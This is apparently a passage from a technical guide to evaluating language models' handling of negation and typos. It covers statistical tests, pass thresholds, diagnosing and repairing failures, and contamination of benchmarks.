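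The tester can also estimate the uncertainty from the data with a cluster bootstrap. This draws whole templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Elkins and Chun resampled their dilemmas this way. Although GPT-5.2 gave up to 1,680 answers, the interval for its index of 0.37 runs from 0.16 to 0.62, because there were only 14 dilemmas. With five templates, even this method is unreliable, and the best remedy is to write more templates.

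### Comparing paired answers

McNemar's test compares a model's answers to the same items before and after an edit. It uses only the items the model got right one time and wrong the other, because the rest don't show whether the edit made it worse. In the typo example, 22 reviews went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If typos had no systematic effect, each of these 26 reviews would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would then have a probability of about 0.0005, so chance is a poor explanation.

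The net loss is 18 reviews, or 9 points. A less accurate model might lose the same 9 points because 58 reviews changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 0.09, which is much weaker evidence. Reporting only the two accuracies would hide this difference.

The same test can compare two models on the same items, using the items that only one of them gets right. It assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same template may not be, so a tester who uses templates should resample the templates instead.

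Running many tests produces some false alarms. If a tester checks 20 capabilities that an edit doesn't affect, using independent tests with a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Elkins and Chun ran 224 tests, one for each combination of model and dilemma, using an extension of McNemar's test to more than two versions. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%. They report that wording had an effect in 61.9% of the combinations. That figure can't be exact, since 138 of 224 is 61.6% and 139 is 62.1%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

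### Asking the same question several times

At a temperature above 0, random variation between answers can look like the effect of an edit. If a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A tester who runs the original and edited versions once each would count many of these disagreements as failures. To avoid this, the tester can compare the rate of "yes" answers over several runs of each version, or subtract the variation between runs of the original, as Gourabathina and colleagues did.

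Asking the same item repeatedly gives a better estimate for that item. But if the aim is to estimate an average failure rate from 200 answers, 200 different items will normally give a more precise result than 20 items asked ten times each. Repeats are useful when each item matters in itself, as the dilemmas did.

Elkins and Chun chose 30 repeats to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points between wordings. The chance is about 80% for rates such as 10% and 40%, but closer to two thirds for 35% and 65%, because results vary more when rates are near 50%.

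Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more repeatable, though not always identical, and it can exaggerate a difference. A model that endorses an action 45% of the time under one wording and 55% under another may always say "no" to the first and "yes" to the second at temperature 0, which raises the index from 0.1 to 1. Across seven models, the average index rose from 0.67 to 0.80 at temperature 0. Elkins and Chun conclude that random sampling partly hides the problem, but in their earlier account they reported a p-value of 0.875 for the increase, so there is little evidence that the index rises at all. A test is most useful at the temperature that the finished product will use.

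### Setting a pass threshold

A tester who sees the results first can nearly always find a threshold that the preferred model meets. The threshold should therefore be in writing before the run, and it should come from the use of the model. Suppose the shop can tolerate wrong labels on at most 5% of negated reviews. A reasonable rule is to pass the model only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than 5%. The number of items then determines how many failures are allowed:

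| Independent items | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 200 | 4 | 3% | 63% |
| 500 | 16 | 4% | 97% |

All three tests protect the shop about equally well from a model at the limit. But the small test would reject a good model, one with a true failure rate of 2%, 70% of the time. If writing 500 independent items is too expensive, the shop has to accept either that risk or a looser limit.

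The written plan should also specify the prompt, the temperature, the number of repeats and how to treat unreadable answers. It should specify whether the limit applies to the average or separately to each form of negation and each correct answer. Faulty items will still turn up after the run. Someone who hasn't seen the models' answers should decide which ones to remove from every model's results.

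Elkins and Chun followed this practice when they tested whether a language model could replace their coders. They required a score of at least 0.70 on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. GPT-4o mini failed with a score of 0.35, although its accuracy of 81% might have looked good enough if they had chosen the threshold afterwards.

Their cut-offs for the index are less useful. They suggest that a model scoring below 0.2 could work without special review and that one scoring 0.5 or above should need human confirmation of every judgement, but they stress that nobody has validated these cut-offs. GPT-5.2's interval, from 0.16 to 0.62, includes both. For financial questions they suggest a stricter cut-off of 0.1, which a perfectly stable model could exceed by chance with 30 answers per wording.

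## Finding the cause of a failure and testing a repair

When a model misses its threshold, the tester has to find out why, because different causes need different repairs. More training data won't help if the answer key is wrong, and a clearer prompt won't help if the model has never learned how "no longer" changes the meaning of a sentence.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The checks below go from the least work to the most. This order makes sense because fine-tuning a model on items with wrong labels would teach it wrong answers.

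| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People who haven't seen the answer key relabel the failed items, mixed with passed ones. | They disagree with the key on many failed items. |
| An unclear prompt | Ask the same thing in other words, and give the original prompt to people. | The failures disappear with a clearer wording, or people fail too. |
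| Answer bias | Compare accuracy where "yes" is right with accuracy where "no" is right. | The errors favour one answer, even on sentences without negation. |
| Too few examples of the form in training | Fine-tune the model on a few new items of this form. | It now passes other items of this form and does as well as before on the old test set. |
| The model doesn't acquire the concept even when shown it | Fine-tune it on more items, varied enough to rule out simpler rules. | It still fails on new items. |

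The tester needs to relabel passed items too, because a wrong label can make a wrong answer count as right. Removing faulty items only from the failures would inflate the model's score.

Published tests also contain wrong labels. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a negated version of the NLI data set RTE. The premise is that the Marks & Spencer board will not reconsider a higher bid for the company from Philip Green. The hypothesis, that Green does not try to take over the company, is labelled as entailed. The paper's model correctly classified it as not entailed, but this was scored as an error.

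Suppose a model fails on 60 of 200 negation items. Relabelling removes 10 items, 8 of which the model had failed, and a clearer question fixes 12 of the remaining failures. That leaves 40 failures in 190 items. If 36 of them contain "no longer", with errors in both directions, answer bias is an unlikely explanation. The main suspected cause is then too few examples of "no longer" in training, which fine-tuning can test.

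If a company doesn't let customers fine-tune its model, the tester can put worked examples in the prompt instead. This is a weaker check, because a model may fail to use examples in a prompt even if it could have learned from them in fine-tuning.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed a way to separate a gap in the training data from a weakness in the model. They give a trained model a small dose of the items it fails on, much like a vaccine, and then measure its accuracy on both the old test set and new items of the same type. They distinguish three outcomes:

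| Old test set | New items | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety. |
| No change | No change | The model has a weakness that some exposure doesn't cure. |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may rise or not | The new items conflict with the original data, for example because their labels follow different patterns. |

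Liu and colleagues applied this to Naik and colleagues' stress tests, using two NLI models trained on MultiNLI and up to 1,000 items per test. On the negation test, 100 items were enough for one model, ESIM, to close more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the old test set and the negation test, while keeping its accuracy on the old set. Neither model closed much of the gap on the spelling test, and a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better.

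They conclude that the negation test exposed an easily filled gap in the training data and the spelling test a deeper weakness in the models. Neither conclusion extends well to negation or misspelling in general. The negation test only adds an irrelevant clause, which a model can learn to ignore. Misspellings vary so much that 1,000 items may be too few to teach a model to handle them. Belinkov and Bisk's translation system did learn to handle neighbouring-key errors when they appeared throughout its training text.

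A test of numerical reasoning shows how a model can improve quickly without learning the concept. After training on 100 items, ESIM closed the whole gap but became much less accurate on the old test set. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the numerical items correctly, so the model probably learned such rules rather than arithmetic. They also warn that inoculation is not very informative when most of the new items have the same label, since the model can learn to give that label.

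Repairing a model often lowers its accuracy on the original test set. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training a RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 edited items improved its answers to edited questions about tables but lowered its accuracy on the original test sets.

### Whether the training data gave the model a chance

Suppose the training reviews contain "not good" and "not reliable", both labelled negative, but never "not bad". These reviews fit equally well with a rule that "not" reverses the verdict and a rule that "not" makes a review negative. A model that fails on "not bad" has then learned a rule that fits its training data.

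In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data determine the right generalisation. Otherwise, a tester can't know whether a failure comes from the model or from data too limited for any model to learn that generalisation. Formally, they require the training data to include every operation with every kind of input it can receive.

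They illustrate this with eight sentences of the form "if P, then Q" or "if P, then not Q", where P and Q can each be true or false. Four well-chosen sentences are enough for training because they show "not" applied to a true and a false statement, and "if" with all four combinations of truth values. This determines the answers to the other four.

A fair test can still be very hard. Geiger and colleagues trained six small networks on 500,000 artificial NLI items containing negations and words such as "every" and "no", along with the right answers for the phrases within each sentence. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%. Two networks with the structure of the problem built in scored 80% and 90%. Since the data were sufficient, the researchers attribute the low scores to the design of the standard networks. None of the six had any pretraining, so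 their scores can't be used to predict how current language models would perform.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied the idea to ordinary English in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Their data set NMoNLI has 1,202 items and is the negated half of MoNLI, from which She and colleagues later built ScoNe. In one item, the premise is "The three children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis is that they are not holding flowers. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but it wouldn't if "not" were removed from both.

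Four models trained on SNLI mostly gave the wrong answer to these items. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, so the models had seen few examples like the test items. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. Training data may therefore contain many sentences with "not" without showing how "not" affects this kind of inference.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on part of NMoNLI. The training items used nouns such as "person" and "food", while the test items used others, such as "dog" and "building". This prevented the models from memorising noun pairs, but it was fair because they already handled the relations between such nouns in sentences without negation. The accuracies are percentages:

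| Model | SNLI, before | NMoNLI, before | SNLI, after | NMoNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (ignores word order) | 78.9 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

All four models learned to answer the negated items, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. BERT's poor handling of negation before fine-tuning, which seemed the worst of the four, was due more to a lack of the right training examples than to its design.

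Every item in NMoNLI is negated, so a model fine-tuned on it could learn to always reverse the relation between the nouns, with or without "not", and still get a perfect score on it. Testing the fine-tuned model on the half of MoNLI without negation would expose this, but the main results don't include that score.

By Geiger and colleagues' standard, She and colleagues' test of double negation was probably unfair to the DeBERTa model trained on MoNLI, because MoNLI has no items with two negations.

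Users still need correct behaviour, whatever the training data contained. If a model misreads "not allergic to penicillin" in a patient's record, knowing that it had seen few similar examples doesn't help the patient. Outsiders also can't tell whether a test is fair without knowing what the pretraining text contained.

Both positions can be right because they concern different decisions. Failing an unfair test is a good reason to reject a model for a particular job, but not a good reason to conclude that this kind of model can't learn negation, or to replace the model before trying better data.

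A model may also have acquired a concept but not use it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models which answer negated questions wrongly still have components that process negation correctly. Attention in the late layers promotes shortcut answers, and disabling the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few examples could therefore work by changing which components determine the answer, without teaching the model anything new about "not".

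### Early repairs for negation

Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT to avoid completing a negated sentence with the word that made the original true. A program took a sentence from Wikipedia, such as "Humans have a rational soul", and negated it. BERT saw the original followed by the negated version with "soul" hidden, and the training penalised it by

L = −log(1 − p),

where p is the probability it gave to "soul". In other examples the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and BERT had to keep its old predictions. This was meant to stop it from forgetting what it knew.

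They tested the result on negated facts, such as "iOS is not developed by ...". The table shows the percentage of cases in which BERT's first choice made the statement false. The control had only the training that preserves old predictions.

| Source of the facts | Original BERT | Control | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| ConceptNet | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
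| Google-RE | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Accuracy on the facts without negation changed by less than half a point. The control accounted for more than half of the improvement on SQuAD and ConceptNet, but on the other two sources the whole improvement came from the negated sentences.

The repair clearly helped on only one of three NLI tests with negation. After further fine-tuning for each task, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on RTE, but only from 44.2% to 46.0% on SNLI and from 60.6% to 60.9% on MultiNLI. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that training on SNLI and MultiNLI, which are much larger than RTE, erased what BERT had learned about negation. A negation test is therefore worth repeating after any later training.

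In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, Rezaei and Blanco (2024) changed RoBERTa's input by adding a paraphrase without negation to each negated sentence. Another model wrote the paraphrases, for example turning "not used in modern times" into "used in the ancient times". Rezaei and Blanco tested this on CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation.

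Adding a paraphrase without the negation raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Adding an ordinary paraphrase, which could still contain a negation, raised it only to 65.7%, so removing the negation accounts for only about 1.4 of the 2.2 points. The rewriting also introduced errors, since only 64 of 100 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

Rezaei and Blanco's baseline result may be more important than their repair. An earlier study reported 54.1% for the same RoBERTa model on CondaQA, while they got 64.9%, mainly by training it for 18 passes through the data instead of 10. This gain of almost 11 points from ordinary training was five times the gain from the paraphrases.

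### Training on affixal cues

Most training of this kind has used a few common negation cues, such as "not" and "never". Tan and Blanco asked in September 2026 whether other cues would work better. They used a task from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), in which the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. For example, "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way", which does. The task needs no human labels because a program can find the cues.

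Tan and Blanco collected about 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, with 214 cues in three equally large groups:

- 167 affixal cues, such as "unable" and "uncomfortable"
- 36 single-word cues, such as "not" and "refuse"
- 11 multi-word cues, such as "no longer" and "rather than"

Of 500 examples checked by hand, 99.8% had the right label. The prediction task is hard. A simple classifier given only the first sentence was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

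They trained each model on one group at a time and then tested it on CondaQA. BERT and RoBERTa also had ordinary training on CondaQA before the test, while the Llama models answered from a prompt without examples. The control trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text without negation, using a standard task about whether one sentence follows another. The accuracies are percentages:

| Model | No extra training | Control | Single-word cues | Multi-word cues | Affixal cues |
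|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 48.6 | 32.3 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 58.9 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Affixal cues helped all four models the most, and a mixture of all three groups never did better. Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle single-word cues fairly well and so have more to learn from the other groups. The affixal group is also more varied. "Not" alone makes up 42% of the single-word examples, while the most frequent affixal cue, "unable", makes up 10% of the affixal ones.

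They repeated the experiment with six cues per group and the same number of examples of each, to separate the effect of cue type from that of cue variety. Affixal cues still came first on CondaQA, but their lead over multi-word cues was at most 0.6 points for every model except BERT.

RoBERTa's 13.9-point gain overstates the benefit of affixal cues. Generic extra training raised RoBERTa from 54.1% to 63.9% in Tan and Blanco's own results, although they write that such training makes models worse. Rezaei and Blanco had already raised the same starting score to 64.9% with longer training. Against either baseline, affixal cues add only three to four points. The larger Llama model gained 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant.

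The Llama models' results on other tests are no more encouraging. When choosing which of two documents answers a query, the smaller model rose from 43.1% to 50.6% after training on affixal cues, and the larger one from 47.8% to 51.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models may have lost a bias without learning to use the negation. BERT and RoBERTa never scored above 21.5% on NMoNLI, whichever cues they were trained on.

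The method needs few resources and is worth trying, but none of the models tested had more than 3 billion parameters, and it didn't eliminate the failures. Training directly on the required behaviour has produced larger gains. A recent example is the retraining method of Yoon and colleagues, who report that it damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2023 benchmark of about 400,000 sentences on which fine-tuning improved the handling of negation but didn't fully solve the problem.

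### Training on text with typos

The usual repair for typos is to include them in the training text, but this could make a model worse on clean text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives some idea of how much worse. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with typos in about 10% of the words and overall noise levels of 20%, 30% and 40%.

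In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the scores stayed within about two points of those from clean training. The exception was GPT-2's score on question answering, which rose from 35.5 to 44.0 at the highest noise level after slight declines at the lower ones. That rise is hard to explain and may be due to chance in one training run. If the test texts were clean, as seems likely, training on typos did little harm to performance on clean text.

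Wrong labels reduced accuracy far more than typos did. Reversing 40% of the sentiment labels cut Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while accuracy with typos at the same noise level was 94.2%. A typo that turns "not" into "now" can make a correct label wrong, so a program that adds typos to training data should follow the same rules as one that makes test items.

These scores measure what the model loses from the repair. To measure what it gains, a tester also needs to test it on misspelt text, including kinds of typo that were left out of the training. Belinkov and Bisk found that training only on neighbouring-key errors did not help models handle real errors. Zhao and colleagues found that general instruction training is no substitute for training on typos.

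### Prompts and reasoning

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining, but there is little recent evidence that it works. Otmakhova and colleagues added warnings about negation to their prompts, and Zhao and colleagues added worked examples with typos. Neither change reliably made models more robust. Tan and Blanco tried only one simple prompt per test and left other prompts to future work.

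Reasoning before answering made Grok 4.1 less sensitive to the wording of Elkins and Chun's dilemmas, but typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning than without it.

A tester can determine whether the change helps one product by running the same items with and without the change and comparing the paired answers. The items should include sentences without negation and sentences in which the negation is irrelevant to the question, because a prompt that warns about "not" could lead the model to reverse correct answers.

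### Testing a repair on forms it has not seen

If a tester splits the items at random into training and test sets, both will contain the same cues, templates and kinds of typo, and a model can pass by learning these peculiarities. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened on a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. After fine-tuning on 400 items, one model closed more than 60% of the gap, probably because the misleading sentence always came last. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the risk that such fine-tuning fits a model to the test's artefacts.

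The remedy is to keep whole forms out of the repair training, for example like this:

| | Use in training | Keep for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negation cues | "not", "never", "un-" | "no longer", "nobody", "by no means" |
| Templates | "The door is not open and the lamp is on." | "When we arrived, the door was not open." |
| Typos | neighbouring keys, missing letters | swapped letters, real errors |

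NMoNLI holds out nouns but not negation cues, so a good score shows that a model can apply "not" to new nouns but doesn't show that it can handle "nobody". Tan and Blanco's test didn't really hold out any kind of cue either. Training on affixal cues raised RoBERTa's accuracy on questions with single-word cues from 57.2% to 70.7%, but before the test RoBERTa also trained on CondaQA itself, which contains all three kinds of cue, so the gain isn't clear evidence that training carries over from one kind to another.

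Holding out a cue such as "no longer" is fair when testing a pretrained language model, because the phrase appeared many times in its pretraining data. It would be unfair for a network trained from scratch, which would have had no examples of the phrase to learn from. It is reasonable to expect that training on "not" will also improve the pretrained model's handling of "no longer". If it doesn't, the tester can add examples of "no longer" to the training data and hold out a different cue.

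The last check is whether the repair makes the model worse on sentences without negation or typos. Repairs can help or harm performance on these. One of Rezaei and Blanco's two kinds of paraphrase raised the score on such sentences from 0.69 to 0.72 in a common-sense task but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 in a pronoun task. Even small losses matter when most inputs are sentences of this kind. Suppose a repair lets the shop's model B label 36 of the 40 negated reviews correctly but lowers its accuracy on the other 960 by four percentage points. The model gains 36 correct labels and loses about 38, so it makes slightly more errors than before.

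## What a passing score predicts

A shop that has repaired its model on kettle reviews may next want to use it on film reviews. A pass on the negation test would be more useful if it predicted accuracy on such out-of-distribution data, meaning text unlike the training data. The evidence that it does is mixed.

### One hundred sentiment models

Yang and colleagues looked for the link in a small experiment. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changing only the random seed. The models had similar accuracy on held-out home and kitchen reviews, as expected from an underspecified training process, but differed in accuracy on reviews from ten other product categories, such as films and television.

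The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on eight slices of the home and kitchen validation reviews. A keyword search produced each slice:

| Slice | Some of the keywords | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | not, n't | 51.6% |
| Negation, second version | no, never, nobody, nothing | 18.7% |
| Shifters | refuse, deny, doubt | 4.5% |
| Modality | would have, could have, should have | 3.6% |
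| Comparison | better, worse, than | 16.6% |
| Mixed opinions | but, however, although | 36.4% |
| Reducers | kind of, a little, somewhat | 14.1% |
| Amplifiers | really, very, extremely | 48.8% |

For each new category, they fitted a linear model that predicts accuracy there from accuracy on home and kitchen reviews, and asked whether adding the slice scores improved the fit. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation between models that the prediction explains. It rises with any added variable, even random numbers, so they used the adjusted version:

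adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

n is the number of models (100) and k is the number of variables. If home and kitchen accuracy alone gave an R² of 0.20, adding eight columns of random numbers would typically raise R² to about 0.27, but adjusted R² would stay at about 0.19.

The slice scores significantly improved the fit for five of the ten categories. Accuracy on random subsets of the reviews didn't improve it similarly, so the gain didn't come simply from measuring the same accuracy more often. The slices also tended to help more when a category's reviews were less like the home and kitchen reviews. Yang and colleagues suggest that home and kitchen accuracy already predicts the closer categories well, so the slices can add little there.

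This is encouraging but weak support for relying on a negation test. The first negation slice is too broad to test negation well. Yang and colleagues call it uninformative and found the rarer modality keywords more useful. The experiment can't show whether carefully written minimal pairs would predict more or less than this slice did.

The fit can also improve when models with higher slice scores did worse in the new category, because the linear model can give a slice a negative weight. Yang and colleagues mention that models may generalise worse when they support a capability better. Adjusted R² describes how well the equation fits the 100 models used to build it, so a stricter check would fit the equation on some of the models and predict the rest. The experiment covers one task and a model from 2018, and the trend with distance is based on only ten categories.

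### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

In a more recent experiment, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They then tested the models on seven other data sets, including the purpose-built set with swapped subjects and objects that McCoy and colleagues used.

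Models that do well on the original task tend to do well on other tests too, which makes any two tests look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated how far a model's score on each unfamiliar set was above or below the score expected from its accuracy on the original task. They did this at many points during training, then correlated these differences between pairs of sets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clear pattern.

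Choosing a model by its score on the purpose-built set can mean picking the worse one for science sentences. After training on SNLI, OLMo2-32B averaged 66.7% on the purpose-built set and 60.7% on science sentences, while OPT-30B averaged 58.8% and 76.8%. Guessing would give 50% on either set.

The two experiments are compatible. Yang and colleagues fitted the direction of each relationship separately for every category, and Boglioni and colleagues found that the direction is unstable. A test score may therefore help predict how a model performs on unfamiliar data, but it is hard to use without some labelled examples of that data. The shop would probably learn more about how its model handles film reviews from a hundred labelled ones than from its negation test.

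Earlier results also suggest that passing targeted tests differs from handling text from new sources. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, at least one model had over 90% accuracy on its original test set and lost no more than three points on the unfamiliar one. But models with over 89% accuracy at recognising duplicate questions scored as low as 51% on CheckList's tests for that task. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some individual tests fell by ten points from one size to the next. Gupta and colleagues warn that test sets designed to challenge a model may not represent ordinary changes such as a new genre.

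### Transfer between kinds of test

If passing one kind of test reflected a general ability, training a model to pass it should also improve the model's results on other kinds. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) examined this with BERT models and the CheckList tests for three tasks. The researchers trained the models on part of the tests and held out either some items from every test, one whole behaviour (such as negating a positive statement), one whole capability (such as negation), or one of the three test types.

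Their score combines ordinary accuracy a with the average pass rate p on the tests as 2ap / (a + p), which is low if either is low. These are the results for models that first trained on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests:

| Kept back from training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Some items of every test | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
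| One behaviour at a time | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| One capability at a time | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |
| One test type at a time | 71.9 | 75.3 | 62.9 |

Training on the tests greatly improved results on new items of the same kind. Most of that gain disappeared on a capability left out of the training, where reading comprehension models scored lower than those without such training. The sentiment models kept more of the gain than the others, so some transfer is possible.

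Training a model to pass one test can make it fail a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. A model trained on only one of these templates can learn that swapping the names always produces a duplicate question, or never does, and then get every example of the other template wrong.

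Several reading models collapsed when, after their ordinary training, they were trained only on the tests. One did very well on new test items, but its share of exactly right answers on ordinary reading questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all, which is enough to pass an invariance test. Mixing in ordinary data largely prevented the collapse. These are all BERT models. Newer models may transfer more of what they learn, but a tester can't assume so from a pass on one capability.

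### Systematicity in negation

A model handles negation systematically if it can apply negation to new combinations of familiar words. For example, someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". In June 2026, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested this with 1,078 sentences from reviews in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. They used GPT-J-6B, from 2021, and Qwen3-4B, which is more recent but small, so the results don't show how current frontier models handle negation.

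Each prompt contained ten worked examples and no instructions. In one task the model had to find the negation cue. In the others the cue was already marked, and the model had to give its scope in one of four formats. The last column shows the accuracy of a fixed rule, and all figures are percentages:

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 (always "not") |
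| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 (cue and everything after it) |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 (same) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 (last word of the sentence) |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 (cue and everything after it) |

The last column shows that a program that always answers "not" does as well as the 64.3% score for finding the cue, so that score is not evidence of partial understanding. Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat a fixed rule, and only in two formats. The zeros are more likely to reflect trouble with the format than with scope, since the same model copied out 76.0% of the scopes correctly. Adding an instruction to the prompt would show how much of the difficulty came from having to guess the task from ten examples.

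Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for a reusable internal representation of each task. They averaged each model's internal values over prompts with worked examples, then inserted the average while the model processed a sentence without examples. For items the model had previously answered correctly, this restored roughly 80% to 90% of the answers about cues but at most half of those about scope. They conclude that the models represent cue-finding more robustly than scope. However, values that merely make the model write "not" could produce much of the cue result, for the same reason that the fixed rule scores well.

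### Passes that mean little

A model can pass because it has learned the test rather than negation. If the test items, or something close to them, were in its training data, this is called contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways this happens. Benchmark creators take questions from the web, other benchmarks and quizzes reuse them, and papers and blogs quote them as examples.

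Developers can also contaminate their own tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers drew a logic test and some training data from the same pool, which they had assumed was only for evaluation. Of the 450 test items, 175 shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing those items changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, so the error would also have distorted comparisons between models.

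Searching training data for words shared with a test misses reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these items. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When reworded items made up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

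Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that benchmark is a poor comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. None of the benchmarks tested negation. If the effect carries over to negation, a fresh test needs new sentence structures as well as new nouns.

Testers who can't search the training data can compare a model's performance on each public item with its performance on a paraphrase. A model that memorised the item should do worse on the paraphrase, while one with the skill should do equally well on both. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an average drop of 7.0 points for six models when 100 exam questions referred to their subject indirectly. Indirect questions may be harder in themselves, so the tester should also reword some new, unpublished items in the same way. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on the public items and from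 90% to 86% on the new ones, about six points of the ten-point drop on the public items need another explanation, such as memorisation.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same comparison on a larger scale. If its title is right, contamination is a bigger problem for a team with a fixed pass threshold than for one that is only choosing the better of two models.

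New items need checking too. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), two language models wrote new NLI items, and usually a single volunteer checked each one. The hypotheses without give-away words were longer than those with them, so the two groups differed in length as well as in the intended feature. The study found no link between exposure to the benchmarks and robustness. It presents this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, not as proof that the models hadn't seen the items.

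Tuning to the test has a similar effect without any leak. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and runs each on the same 200 items. If their errors are independent, the best version will fail on only about 6% by luck, and the team may release it as an improvement. The team can check this by running the chosen version once on items not used to choose it, where its failure rate should return to around 10%. Some of those items should use forms that were left out of the repair training.

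The third kind of empty pass comes from a shortcut inside the test. Partial-input baselines can reveal one, and so can fixed rules such as always answering "not". A tester should run at least the obvious rules like this one before running any model. A poor score from a simple baseline doesn't prove that the test is sound. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* points out that a stronger classifier than its own simple one might find more clues.

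Some tests are also nearly impossible to fail. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that their sentiment model's average confidence was 0.97. Such a model will nearly always pass a directional test that requires confidence not to rise after an edit, because its confidence has little room to rise. The tester can find such tests by checking how far the output could have moved in the wrong direction.

### The dispute over targeted tests

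Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to test sets that researchers build to be hard. They mainly criticize adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that an existing model gets wrong. They argue that this rewards new models for being different, whether or not they are better.

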